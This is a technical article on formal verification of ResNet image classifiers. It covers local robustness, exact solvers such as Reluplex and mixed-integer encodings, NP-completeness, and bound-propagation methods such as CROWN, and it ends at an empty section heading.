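# Formal verification of ResNet image classifiers and the scalability limits of neural network verifiers

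## Residual image classifiers and what a verifier is asked to prove

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that the network has some property for every input in a given set, whereas ordinary testing counts errors on a finite sample of inputs. A verifier is a program that attempts such a proof by analyzing the whole set at once. It returns a proof, an input that violates the property, or no answer. Much of the research concerns image classifiers because an attacker can often make an accurate classifier mislabel an image by changing each pixel by an amount too small to notice. Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples. For a given photograph, a verifier can try to prove that no adversarial example exists nearby.

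Residual networks (ResNets) are a family of image classifiers from 2015 that made very deep networks practical. Verifiers can prove useful properties of a ResNet when the images are small and the network was trained to be easy to verify. They mostly fail on standard ResNets with photographs of ordinary size, because of what these networks compute and how much a proof has to cover.

### From pixel values to class scores

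A classifier is a function $f$ that takes a list of $d$ numbers, the pixel values, and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A color image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so $d$ grows quickly with the size of the picture. Three sizes recur in the literature on verification:

| Dataset | Image size | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 |
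| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64 × 3 | 12,288 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |

Published input sizes do not always match the dataset's nominal image size. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025), the report on the field's yearly contest, describes TinyImageNet inputs as 64 × 64 × 3 but lists an effective input of 9,408 values for the contest network. That is 56 × 56 × 3, so the network presumably takes a cropped image.

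Most of the arithmetic in a ResNet is affine, meaning that it multiplies values by fixed weights and adds a fixed vector. The main affine operation is convolution, which slides a small grid of weights over the image and, at each position, outputs the weighted sum of the values under the grid plus a constant called the bias. Multiplying the image by a single very large matrix, mostly zeros and with the same few weights repeated across its rows, gives the same weighted sums.

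Batch normalization looks like an exception at first. During training it rescales each channel by the mean and variance of the current batch of images, so the output for one image depends on the others. After training the means and variances stay fixed, and *Batch Normalization* (2015), the paper that introduced the technique, points out that the layer then amounts to a single linear transform. Suppose the convolution computes $w \cdot x + b$ for some channel. The frozen normalization multiplies this by $c$ and adds $d$, where

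$$c = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{v + \eta}}, \qquad d = \beta - c\,\mu .$$

Here $\mu$ and $v$ are the stored mean and variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants, and $\eta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The two steps together give $(c\,w) \cdot x + (c\,b + d)$, which is a convolution with different weights. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) uses this folding to speed up networks. A verifier can use the same folding to remove every batch normalization layer before verification starts.

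The remaining operation is the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which the network applies separately to each value $z$ that an affine layer outputs. Without ReLUs, the layers would collapse into a single affine map and verification would be trivial. The network $f$ is instead piecewise affine. Its input space is divided into a great many regions, and within each region every ReLU stays on one of its two branches, so $f$ is affine there.

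### The residual block

Before 2015, adding layers to a network that already worked could make it worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports ImageNet error rates of 27.94% for a plain network with 18 layers and 28.54% for one with 34. The deeper network also had higher error on its training images, so overfitting could not explain the difference. The 34-layer network could match the smaller one by copying its 18 layers and having the other 16 pass their input through unchanged, but training did not find this solution or another as good.

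Their remedy was to give each small group of layers a bypass. A residual block computes

$$y = x + F(x),$$

where $F$ is typically two convolutions with a ReLU between them. The term $x$ travels along the skip connection, and a further ReLU follows the addition. If the best thing for a block to do is close to nothing, training only has to push the weights of $F$ toward zero, which is easier than getting a stack of nonlinear layers to reproduce its own input. With skip connections the 18-layer network had an error of 27.88%, practically the same as before, and the 34-layer network had 25.03%. On CIFAR-10 the same group trained a network of 1,202 layers to below 0.1% training error, although a 110-layer network did better on test images.

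Residual connections fix the degradation seen in deep plain networks, but its cause is less clear. He and colleagues doubted the common explanation, vanishing gradients (the shrinking of the training signal on its way back through the layers), because their plain networks used batch normalization and the gradients they measured had healthy sizes. They guessed that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly and left the cause open. They also found that convolution outputs were generally smaller in residual networks than in plain ones, which fits the idea that a typical block makes a modest correction to its input.

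ResNet-18 is the smallest of the ImageNet models in that paper. It starts with a 7 × 7 convolution and a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small window. Eight residual blocks follow, two at each of four resolutions. Across these blocks, the grid shrinks from 56 × 56 to 7 × 7 positions while the number of channels rises from 64 to 512. Where a block changes these dimensions, its skip connection can carry a 1 × 1 convolution, which is again affine. The network then averages each channel over the grid, and a final affine layer turns the resulting 512 numbers into class scores. The 18 layers in its name are the first convolution, two convolutions in each block and the final affine layer. For a 224 × 224 image, the network has about 2.3 million ReLUs, roughly a third of them directly after the first convolution.

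It is useful to cut the network just before that last layer. Everything up to the 512 numbers is the encoder, the vector itself is the embedding of the image, and the last layer is the head. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, work with a ResNet-18 for ten classes whose head has the form $Az + b$, where $z$ is the embedding. The network prefers class $y$ to class $i$ when

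$$(A_y - A_i) \cdot z + (b_y - b_i) > 0,$$

with $A_y$ the row of $A$ that belongs to class $y$. Seen from the embedding, then, a class decision is a handful of linear inequalities, and this is what later allowed the same group to check statements about concepts such as "wheels" with linear programming. All the nonlinearity sits in the encoder.

### Local robustness as a margin

The property that verifiers most often try to prove is local robustness. Take one image $x_0$ and a perturbation radius $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. The images within that radius form a box:

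$$B = \{x : |x_j - x_{0,j}| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every pixel value } j\}.$$

The classifier is locally robust at $x_0$ if its prediction is the same everywhere in $B$. When the prediction for $x_0$ is also the true class $y$, this is a statement about score differences, and Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write it in the usual form:

$$\min_{i \ne y} \big( f_y(x) - f_i(x) \big) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in B.$$

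The true class must score higher than every other class at every point of the box. The margin is the smallest difference between its score and another class's score. Since subtracting two scores is affine, one can append the subtraction to the network as an extra layer or merge it into the head. The verifier then computes a guaranteed lower bound on each output of the extended network. If all the bounds are above zero, the property holds. A bound below zero alone proves nothing, because it may be loose.

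The boxes are small in one sense and enormous in another. Pixel values are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, which programs rescale to lie between 0 and 1. A radius of 1/255, which one of the CIFAR-10 benchmarks in the 2025 competition uses, therefore lets each value move by a single step. A 32 × 32 color image has 3,072 values with up to three choices each, so the box can hold $3^{3072}$ different images, a number with 1,466 digits. Nobody can test them one by one. (The verifier in fact covers more than that, since it also includes all the fractional values in between.)

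The proof covers only the images in this box. Shifting the whole picture by one pixel or changing the lighting generally produces an image outside it, and a proof for one photograph does not apply to another. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness at the stated radius.

### Proofs, counterexamples and timeouts

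A counterexample is an image inside the box for which the margin is zero or negative. It is easy to check by running the network on the image and reading off the scores. A claim of proof can't be checked this quickly, so the verifier's reliability matters a great deal.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a correct yes or no, though definitions of completeness vary. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a complete method to produce a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) require only that it answer "true" whenever the property is true. A program that looks for counterexamples and answers "true" whenever it finds none is not sound, but they note that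 it counts as complete under their weaker definition.

A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited time. In the competition, each problem has a time limit (100 seconds for the CIFAR-100 ResNets in 2025), and a complete verifier that reaches the limit times out. A sound but incomplete verifier can stop earlier and return "unknown" because its bounds are too loose. In both cases, the image may or may not be robust, and it does not count toward certified accuracy.

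A verifier based on a sound algorithm can still give wrong results because of bugs in its code. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks with 206 counterexamples planted in them, so that any claim of proof on those problems had to be wrong. They found bugs in three established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Szász and colleagues describe a problem that debugging does not remove. Verifiers model the network as computing with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds at every step, and the result depends on the order of the steps. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave on particular hardware or software, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. These networks were malicious by design, so the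 result does not measure how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary ResNet, but it does mean that "proven" refers to the mathematical model of the network.

### Why surviving an attack is not a proof

An attack searches for a counterexample. It usually computes the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the pixels, moves the image a little in the direction that increases the error, returns it to the box if it has left, and repeats this from several starting points. Finding a counterexample settles the question, but a failed search shows only that the paths it tried did not lead to one.

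Failure of this kind has misled researchers before. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. Modified attacks could still find adversarial examples. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) found that attacks also overestimate the robustness of conventionally trained networks, for instance where gradients become numerically unstable near zero. The exact verifier in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack did on the same networks.

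Zhou and colleagues provide perhaps the clearest case of attacks missing a known counterexample. They trained networks to give a wrong answer at one chosen point in the box and correct answers at the points that attacks reached. They then discarded every planted point that a stronger attack could still find, so each remaining problem had a counterexample that the attacks had missed.

### Unstable neurons and a one-neuron block

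To prove a property of every point in the box, a verifier has to track how each ReLU can behave there. Suppose it has established that a ReLU's input $z$ stays between $l$ and $u$. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU outputs $z$ throughout the box, and if $u \le 0$, it outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the verifier can replace it exactly with an affine function. If $l < 0 < u$, the neuron is unstable.

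*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) explains that exact verifiers use computed bounds on $z$, not its true range, to decide whether a neuron needs separate treatment. Loose bounds can therefore make a neuron appear unstable when the true range of $z$ lies entirely on one side of zero and tighter bounds would have shown this.

If every neuron is stable, the network is affine on the whole box. Each score difference then has the form $a \cdot x + k$, and its minimum over the box is exactly

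$$a \cdot x_0 + k - \epsilon \sum_j |a_j| .$$

That is a few thousand multiplications for a CIFAR image. Verification is difficult because of the unstable neurons, each of which can double the number of cases an exact method has to consider.

A residual block with a single neuron is enough to see this at work. Let

$$y = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

The skip connection carries $x$, the other branch computes $F(x) = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and for simplicity no ReLU follows the addition. The neuron is unstable because its input can have either sign. For negative $x$, the ReLU outputs zero and $y = x$. For positive $x$, the ReLU outputs $x$, the two branches cancel, and $y = 0$, so the output range is exactly $[-1, 0]$. A method that doesn't split into these two cases must account for both branches starting from the same $x$ to get this range.

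## Exact solving, 2017 to 2019

The split that gives the exact range of the one-neuron block works for any ReLU network. Suppose $k$ neurons are unstable over the box. Once we fix the sign of each one's input, the network becomes affine, and looking for a counterexample becomes a linear program, a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Computers solve linear programs quickly even when the list is long, but $k$ neurons allow up to $2^k$ combinations of signs. Twenty unstable neurons can give up to about a million linear programs, and 300 can give up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

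Many combinations contradict each other or the limits on the input, so a well-designed program can discard them in groups. The first complete verifiers differ mainly in how they do this.

### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) delays as long as possible the choice of whether to treat each ReLU as active or inactive. It starts from the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex gives every variable a value so that all the equations hold, although some values may lie outside their bounds. It then moves one such value back within its bounds, adjusts others to keep the equations true, and repeats. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable has room to move in the direction that would help, the program has no solution.

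Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, its input $z$ and its output $h$, and lets their values temporarily violate $h = \max(0, z)$ during the search. In the residual block from the previous section, $z = x$ and $y = x - h$, with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ and $h \ge 0$. To check whether $y$ can be $-0.5$ or less, Reluplex starts with all variables at 0, so $y$ is too high. Setting $y$ to $-0.5$ breaks the second equation, and raising $h$ to 0.5 repairs it. These values violate the ReLU constraint, because the input is 0 and the output is 0.5. Reluplex can set $h$ back to 0, and with $y$ still at $-0.5$, the equations then require $x$ and $z$ to be $-0.5$. Since $\max(0, -0.5) = 0$, all the constraints now hold, and Reluplex has found a solution without splitting the ReLU into cases.

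If $y$ were 0.5 or more, $x$ would also be at least 0.5, because $x = y + h$ and $h$ is never negative. The ReLU would then be active, so $h$ would equal $x$ and $y$ would be 0, a contradiction. So $y$ must be less than 0.5, and proving this again requires no split.

In a larger network, repairing one ReLU can break another, and the repairs may go on forever. After five repairs of the same ReLU, the implementation therefore splits the search into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. A split also tightens the bounds on other neurons. Katz and colleagues often needed to split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs.

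They tested the method on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were meant to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with less than 3 megabytes of weights. Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs score the possible advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict".

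Deciding local robustness at a single input took between one second and about four hours, depending on the input and the radius. At one input, the proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds for a radius of 0.1. Checking one property about consistent advice in a larger region took just over two days, and another check did not finish within the time limit. Verification also revealed a defect, an input for which a network disagreed with the lookup table it was supposed to reproduce.

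General-purpose solvers did much worse. On eight simple queries with a limit of four hours each, the commercial optimizer Gurobi solved three, all of them without splitting, and timed out whenever it had to split. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. (It used floating-point arithmetic with checks on the accumulated rounding error, so Katz and colleagues did not claim strict soundness for the implementation.)

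Even a classifier for small images has far more inputs than an ACAS Xu network. The grayscale images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, are 28 × 28 pixels, so a classifier takes 784 input values. According to *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, verifying even a small MNIST network with Reluplex was computationally infeasible.

### A ReLU as a mixed-integer constraint

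The other early approach was to write the whole problem down for an existing optimizer. A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and a variable that can only be 0 or 1 is enough to express the choice between the two branches of a ReLU. Take an unstable ReLU with input $z$, output $h$ and bounds $l \le z \le u$. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, encodes it with a binary variable $a$ and four inequalities:

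$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le z - l(1-a), \qquad h \le u\,a .$$

If $a = 0$, the last inequality gives $h \le 0$, so $h = 0$, and $h \ge z$ then gives $z \le 0$. If $a = 1$, the third inequality becomes $h \le z$, so $h = z$, and $h \ge 0$ then gives $z \ge 0$. In each case the remaining inequality only repeats a bound on $z$. Convolutions and skip connections are linear equations and go into the program unchanged. The verifier adds the limits on the pixels and the condition that some wrong class scores higher than the true one. If the program has no solution, the box contains no such misclassification.

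For the residual block, $z = x$, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$. Setting $a = 0$ gives $h = 0$ and $y = x \le 0$, and setting $a = 1$ gives $h = x$ and $y = 0$. These are the two cases from the previous section.

An optimizer first lets each $a$ take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into a linear program that allows every solution the original allows, and usually others. If this relaxed program has no solution, the proof is finished. Otherwise the optimizer fixes one $a$ to 0 and then to 1, and solves the relaxed program again for each value.

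The bounds $l$ and $u$ appear in the constraints, so the looser they are, the more the relaxed program permits. With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the relaxed program for the block happens to give the exact range $[-1, 0]$. If we only had the bounds $l = -10$ and $u = 10$, both values of $a$ would still lead to the right answer, but the relaxed program would allow $h$ to be as large as $(x + 10)/2$. At $x = -1$ this is 4.5, so the lower limit on $y$ would drop from $-1$ to $-5.5$. In a network with thousands of neurons, this slack forces the optimizer to split repeatedly.

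In tests by Tjeng and colleagues on a small MNIST network, the final program took 0.08 seconds on average when they computed bounds for the box around each image, and 56 seconds when they computed bounds for all possible images and imposed the box only afterwards. They also report finding the smallest change that fools a small digit classifier two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, although they took the Reluplex times from another paper instead of running both programs on one machine.

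### NP-completeness and what it leaves open

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input to a given network satisfies one list of linear constraints while the output satisfies another. For an NP-complete problem, a yes answer always has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. But an algorithm that solved every instance quickly could also be used to solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

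The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. An affine neuron can compute "not r" as $1 - r$. For a clause with the three entries $q_1, q_2, q_3$, the network computes

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

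which is 0 if all three entries are 0, and exactly 1 if one, two or three of them are 1. Adding up the results for $n$ clauses gives $n$ only if every clause is true. A verifier that could always tell quickly whether the output can reach $n$ would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

This still leaves fractional inputs to rule out, and here the original proof had a mistake. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that the part of the network meant to exclude fractions lets them through. They replaced it with

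$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12 ,$$

which is zero only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. They also filled a gap in the argument that a yes answer has a short certificate. The theorem survives, and in a stronger form, since they proved that the problem remains hard for networks with a single hidden layer.

NP-completeness describes the worst case over all networks. It does not determine how long a proof takes for a particular ResNet and photograph, since the networks in the reduction are built to encode logic puzzles. Sälzer and Lange point out that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because a program can then try every combination of branches. The same reasoning applies to unstable neurons. Ten of them require at most 1,024 linear programs, however many stable neurons the network has. Still, the theorem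 means that future algorithms should not be expected to be fast on every network, and a network trained without regard to verification may well be among the slow ones.

### A residual network with 107,496 ReLUs

In a paper at ICLR 2019, Tjeng and colleagues applied their verifier to a CIFAR-10 residual network with nine convolutional layers in four blocks, followed by two fully connected layers. The network has 107,496 ReLUs, which they reported was several orders of magnitude more than any complete verifier had handled before. With a perturbation radius of 8/255 and a limit of 20 minutes per image, the solver timed out on only 0.31% of the test images.

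That figure overstates the result, because the network classifies only 27.07% of the test images correctly and the others need no proof. The verifier proved robustness for 22.40% of all test images, found counterexamples for another 4.36%, and left 0.31% undecided, which is roughly one in ninety of the correctly classified images. That is still a very high success rate, but an incomplete method had already certified 21.48% of the test images, so the exact solver raised the certified share by less than one percentage point.

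The weights came from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), which trains networks to have a low provable bound on worst-case error. This kind of certified training leaves few neurons unstable. On average, the computed bounds allowed only 1,906 of the 107,496 ReLUs (1.8%) to change sign within the box. Another 89% were always active and 9% always inactive. The network was therefore close to affine around a typical image, and the solver did not have to split for at least half of the images.

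Other networks in the same experiments show that the total number of ReLUs explains little about how hard a network is to verify. The second-to-last column gives the average number of wrong classes, out of nine, that the bounds alone ruled out.

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable | Classes excluded | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, MNIST | certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
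| Small convolutional, MNIST | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, MNIST | certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer, MNIST | certified, other method | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | certified | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15 s |

The radius is 0.1 for the MNIST networks, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The first two networks have the same architecture, but the second, which was trained on adversarial examples instead of provable bounds, took almost forty times as long. Neither size nor the number of unstable neurons fully explains the times, since the smallest network in the table was the slowest, and the residual network had the most unstable neurons but was still fast. For the residual network, the bounds had excluded most of the wrong classes before the solver started, and many of the test images were misclassified even without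 a perturbation.

Even on handwritten digits, the method worked poorly unless the network was trained to make verification easier. Xiao and colleagues gave the same solver an hour per image on an adversarially trained MNIST network, and it found proofs for 19 of the first 100 test images. After they changed the training to make most weights zero or nearly zero and removed the smallest weights, the solver found proofs for 89% of the test set within two minutes per image.

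### Marabou and the solvers of 2025 and 2026

Marabou is the direct successor of Reluplex, but the version described in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) no longer uses the Reluplex procedure by default. At each stage of the search, it adds up how badly the current values violate the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce that total to zero. It also uses the total to guide its choice of the next neuron to split. Marabou recomputes bounds through the layers after every split, and it can pass the problem to Gurobi as a mixed-integer program. It came second in the 2023 verification competition and first among the tools that ran without a graphics processor.

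It does not appear among the seven ranked tools of the 2025 competition. Kaulen and colleagues report that NeuralSAT placed second. Like Reluplex, NeuralSAT combines logical search over the branches with reasoning about linear constraints. The winner, α,β-CROWN, still uses the mixed-integer encoding, but only for smaller networks.

Recent work on Marabou has focused more on reliability and repeated use than on larger images. Marabou can write out a proof for a separate program to check, which guards against bugs in the verifier. The proof records every split, so its size can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. They propose proving the property on a smaller network that encloses the behavior of the original, but had not yet evaluated the idea. In *Incremental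 Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) save time when a user asks a series of related questions, for instance to find the largest radius at which an image is robust. If Marabou has shown that a combination of branches is impossible in a large box, it can skip that combination in any smaller box inside it. This made Marabou up to 1.9 times faster, which is useful but small when each unstable neuron can double the number of cases.

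## Bound propagation through residual blocks, 2018 to 2020

The incomplete method that certified nearly as many images as the exact solver of 2019 relies on bound propagation. It starts from the limits on the pixels and computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on every neuron, layer by layer, without trying combinations of branches. The share of proof attempts that succeed with such a method depends largely on how much information it keeps about the values in one layer before moving to the next.

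### Interval bounds

The cheapest option is to record one interval per neuron. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its center $\mu$ and its radius $r$. An affine layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ turns these into

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r ,$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with all minus signs removed. A ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so the verifier applies it to the two ends of the interval. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

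In the one-neuron block $y = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the skip connection carries $x$, which lies between $-1$ and $1$, and the ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives $[-2, 1]$, three times as wide as the true range $[-1, 0]$. Reaching $-2$ would require $x = -1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = 1$ at the same time. Interval subtraction includes this impossible case because it does not account for both branches starting from the same $x$.

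Plain networks also have this problem, because the neurons in a layer share their inputs. For instance, two class scores both depend on the same embedding. Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the subtraction of the scores into the head, but this corrects only the last step. If a network wasn't trained with interval bounds in mind, the errors from earlier layers usually leave the bounds too loose for a proof.

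### Linear bounds and backward substitution

A verifier can keep track of shared inputs by bounding each neuron with a linear function instead of two numbers. CROWN, the method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, encloses every unstable ReLU between two straight lines. This is a linear relaxation. For an input $z$ between $l$ and $u$ and an output $h$, the lines are

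$$\alpha z \;\le\; h \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

The upper line passes through $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 keeps it below the graph. Stable neurons need no relaxation.

To compute a lower bound on a margin, the verifier starts with the margin as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last ReLU layer, plus a constant. It replaces each ReLU output with the ReLU's lower line if the weight is positive, and with its upper line if the weight is negative. The result is a linear function of the inputs to those ReLUs that never exceeds the margin. These inputs are affine functions of the previous layer, so the verifier substitutes them, collects the coefficients for each neuron, and repeats the procedure one layer further back. At the pixels,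 the bound has the form $a \cdot x + k$. Its minimum over the box, $a \cdot x_0 + k - \epsilon \sum_j |a_j|$, is a guaranteed lower bound on the margin.

The lines depend on $l$ and $u$, so the verifier has to find these first. It works forward from the first hidden layer, running a separate backward substitution for each layer's neurons, and then bounds the margins. With $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, this takes on the order of $m^2 n^3$ operations. Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, but they tested only fully connected networks, without convolutions or skip connections.

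DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019, uses the same kind of bounding lines and is equally precise. As it works backward through the network, it also computes a provisional bound at every layer from the intervals already computed there, and keeps the tightest one.

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, work through a small example that shows how much substitution can gain. It has two inputs, $x_1$ between $-2$ and 2 and $x_2$ between $-1$ and 3, and computes

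$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2), \quad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(-3x_1 + 4x_2),$$
$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(4p - 2q), \quad t = \mathrm{ReLU}(2p + q), \quad \text{output} = t - 2s .$$

Interval propagation bounds the output between $-56$ and 32. Backward substitution with every adjustable slope set to 0 narrows this range to between $-42$ and 24.3. The network is small enough to solve by hand, and its exact range is $-33$ to about 18.9, so about 40% of the error in each interval bound remains.

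### Adding coefficients at a skip connection

Backward substitution needs one more rule for a residual network, because a block's input reaches its output along two paths. In the one-neuron block, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so the lines are $\alpha x \le h \le (x + 1)/2$. The output $y = x - h$ has coefficient 1 on the skip connection and $-1$ on the ReLU. For a lower bound on $y$, the negative coefficient calls for the upper line, so the ReLU branch contributes $-\tfrac12 x - \tfrac12$. Both branches now refer to the same $x$, and the verifier can add their coefficients:

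$$y \;\ge\; x - \tfrac12 x - \tfrac12 \;=\; \tfrac12 x - \tfrac12 \;\ge\; -1 .$$

For an upper bound it uses the lower line and gets

$$y \;\le\; x - \alpha x \;=\; (1 - \alpha)\,x \;\le\; 1 - \alpha .$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the range is $[-1, 0]$, which is exact. Most of the improvement over interval bounds comes from adding the two branches' coefficients before substituting numbers, which lets parts of the branches cancel.

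The same rule works for a block with thousands of neurons. Let the row vector $A$ hold the coefficients on the block's output. The skip connection passes $A$ on unchanged, or multiplies it by the weights of its 1 × 1 convolution if it has one. The other branch passes $A$ back through its convolutions and relaxed ReLUs, which gives a second row vector at the block's input. The verifier adds the two vectors and continues with the sum.

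The verifier must add the coefficient vectors from both branches before going further back. The block's input is usually the output of an earlier ReLU. If one branch contributes the coefficient 1 and the other $-\tfrac12$, the sum is $\tfrac12$, and a lower bound needs only that ReLU's lower line. If the verifier replaced the ReLU separately in each branch, it would use the lower line for the positive coefficient and the upper line for the negative one, and the gap between the lines would make the bound unnecessarily loose.

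Xu and colleagues turned this into an algorithm for arbitrary networks and published it as a software library, auto_LiRPA. The algorithm treats a network as a graph in which each operation is a node. The output node starts with coefficient 1 and all others with 0. The program counts how many later operations use each node's value, adds up the coefficients passed back from those operations, and processes the node only once all of them have arrived. It handles a skip connection the same way, as a node whose value is used by two later operations.

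A few earlier programs could bound residual networks, including the one from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, which also supplied the weights for the exact solver of 2019. Their developers had derived and coded the bounding rules by hand for particular architectures. With auto_LiRPA, a researcher can pass in an existing model written in PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks, and get bounds without deriving any rules. Kaulen and colleagues list auto_LiRPA as the basis of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition.

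Even with support for any graph, full CROWN is slow on a ResNet. One backward substitution for one output takes roughly as much computation as one gradient. A ten-class classifier needs only nine of them for its margins, but full CROWN also needs them for the hidden neurons, and a ResNet has hundreds of thousands. Xu and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid that computes intervals for all hidden neurons and runs the backward substitution only from the final outputs. The hybrid is fast enough to use during training, but its ReLU lines are looser because they are computed from interval bounds.

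### Choosing the slope of the lower line

Since every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, a verifier can choose whichever value helps most. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, made the lower line parallel to the upper one. CROWN chooses the slope that leaves the smallest area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is

$$\tfrac12 \alpha\, l^2 + \tfrac12 (1 - \alpha)\, u^2 ,$$

which is smallest at one of the extremes: $\alpha = 1$ if $u$ is at least as large as $|l|$, and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, this raised the average radius that Zhang and colleagues could certify from 0.00134 to 0.00169, an improvement of 26%, and took nearly twice as long.

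Minimizing the area is only a rule of thumb, because the best slope depends on how the network uses the neuron's output. For $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on $[-1, 1]$, $\alpha = 1$ gives the exact upper bound. If the block adds the ReLU instead of subtracting it, the lower bound on $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is $-(1 + \alpha)$. The true minimum is $-1$, so $\alpha = 0$ is exact and $\alpha = 1$ gives $-2$. The neuron has the same bounds in both blocks, so no rule based only on $l$ and $u$ can choose the best slope for both.

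The best slope can also lie between the extremes of 0 and 1. In the example from Xu and colleagues, the lower bound of $-42$ depends on the lower line of a single neuron, $q$. Raising that line's slope from 0 to about 0.08, with everything else fixed, improves the bound to $-40.7$. Raising it to 1, the area rule's choice, worsens the bound to $-66$, which is below the interval bound of $-56$.

α-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes automatically. It computes how the final bound changes with each slope, moves all the slopes a little in the direction that tightens the bound, and repeats. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it optimizes the bounds on the hidden layers together with those on the output. The search can stop at any time, because the slopes give a valid bound even when they are not the best ones. In the block with the subtraction, the upper bound $1 - \alpha$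 falls steadily as $\alpha$ grows, so the search ends at $\alpha = 1$.

Better slopes can't remove the error from the upper lines. In the small example, much of the gap between $-40.7$ and the true minimum of $-33$ would remain. Closing it completely generally requires splitting unstable neurons into cases.

### Zonotopes and star sets

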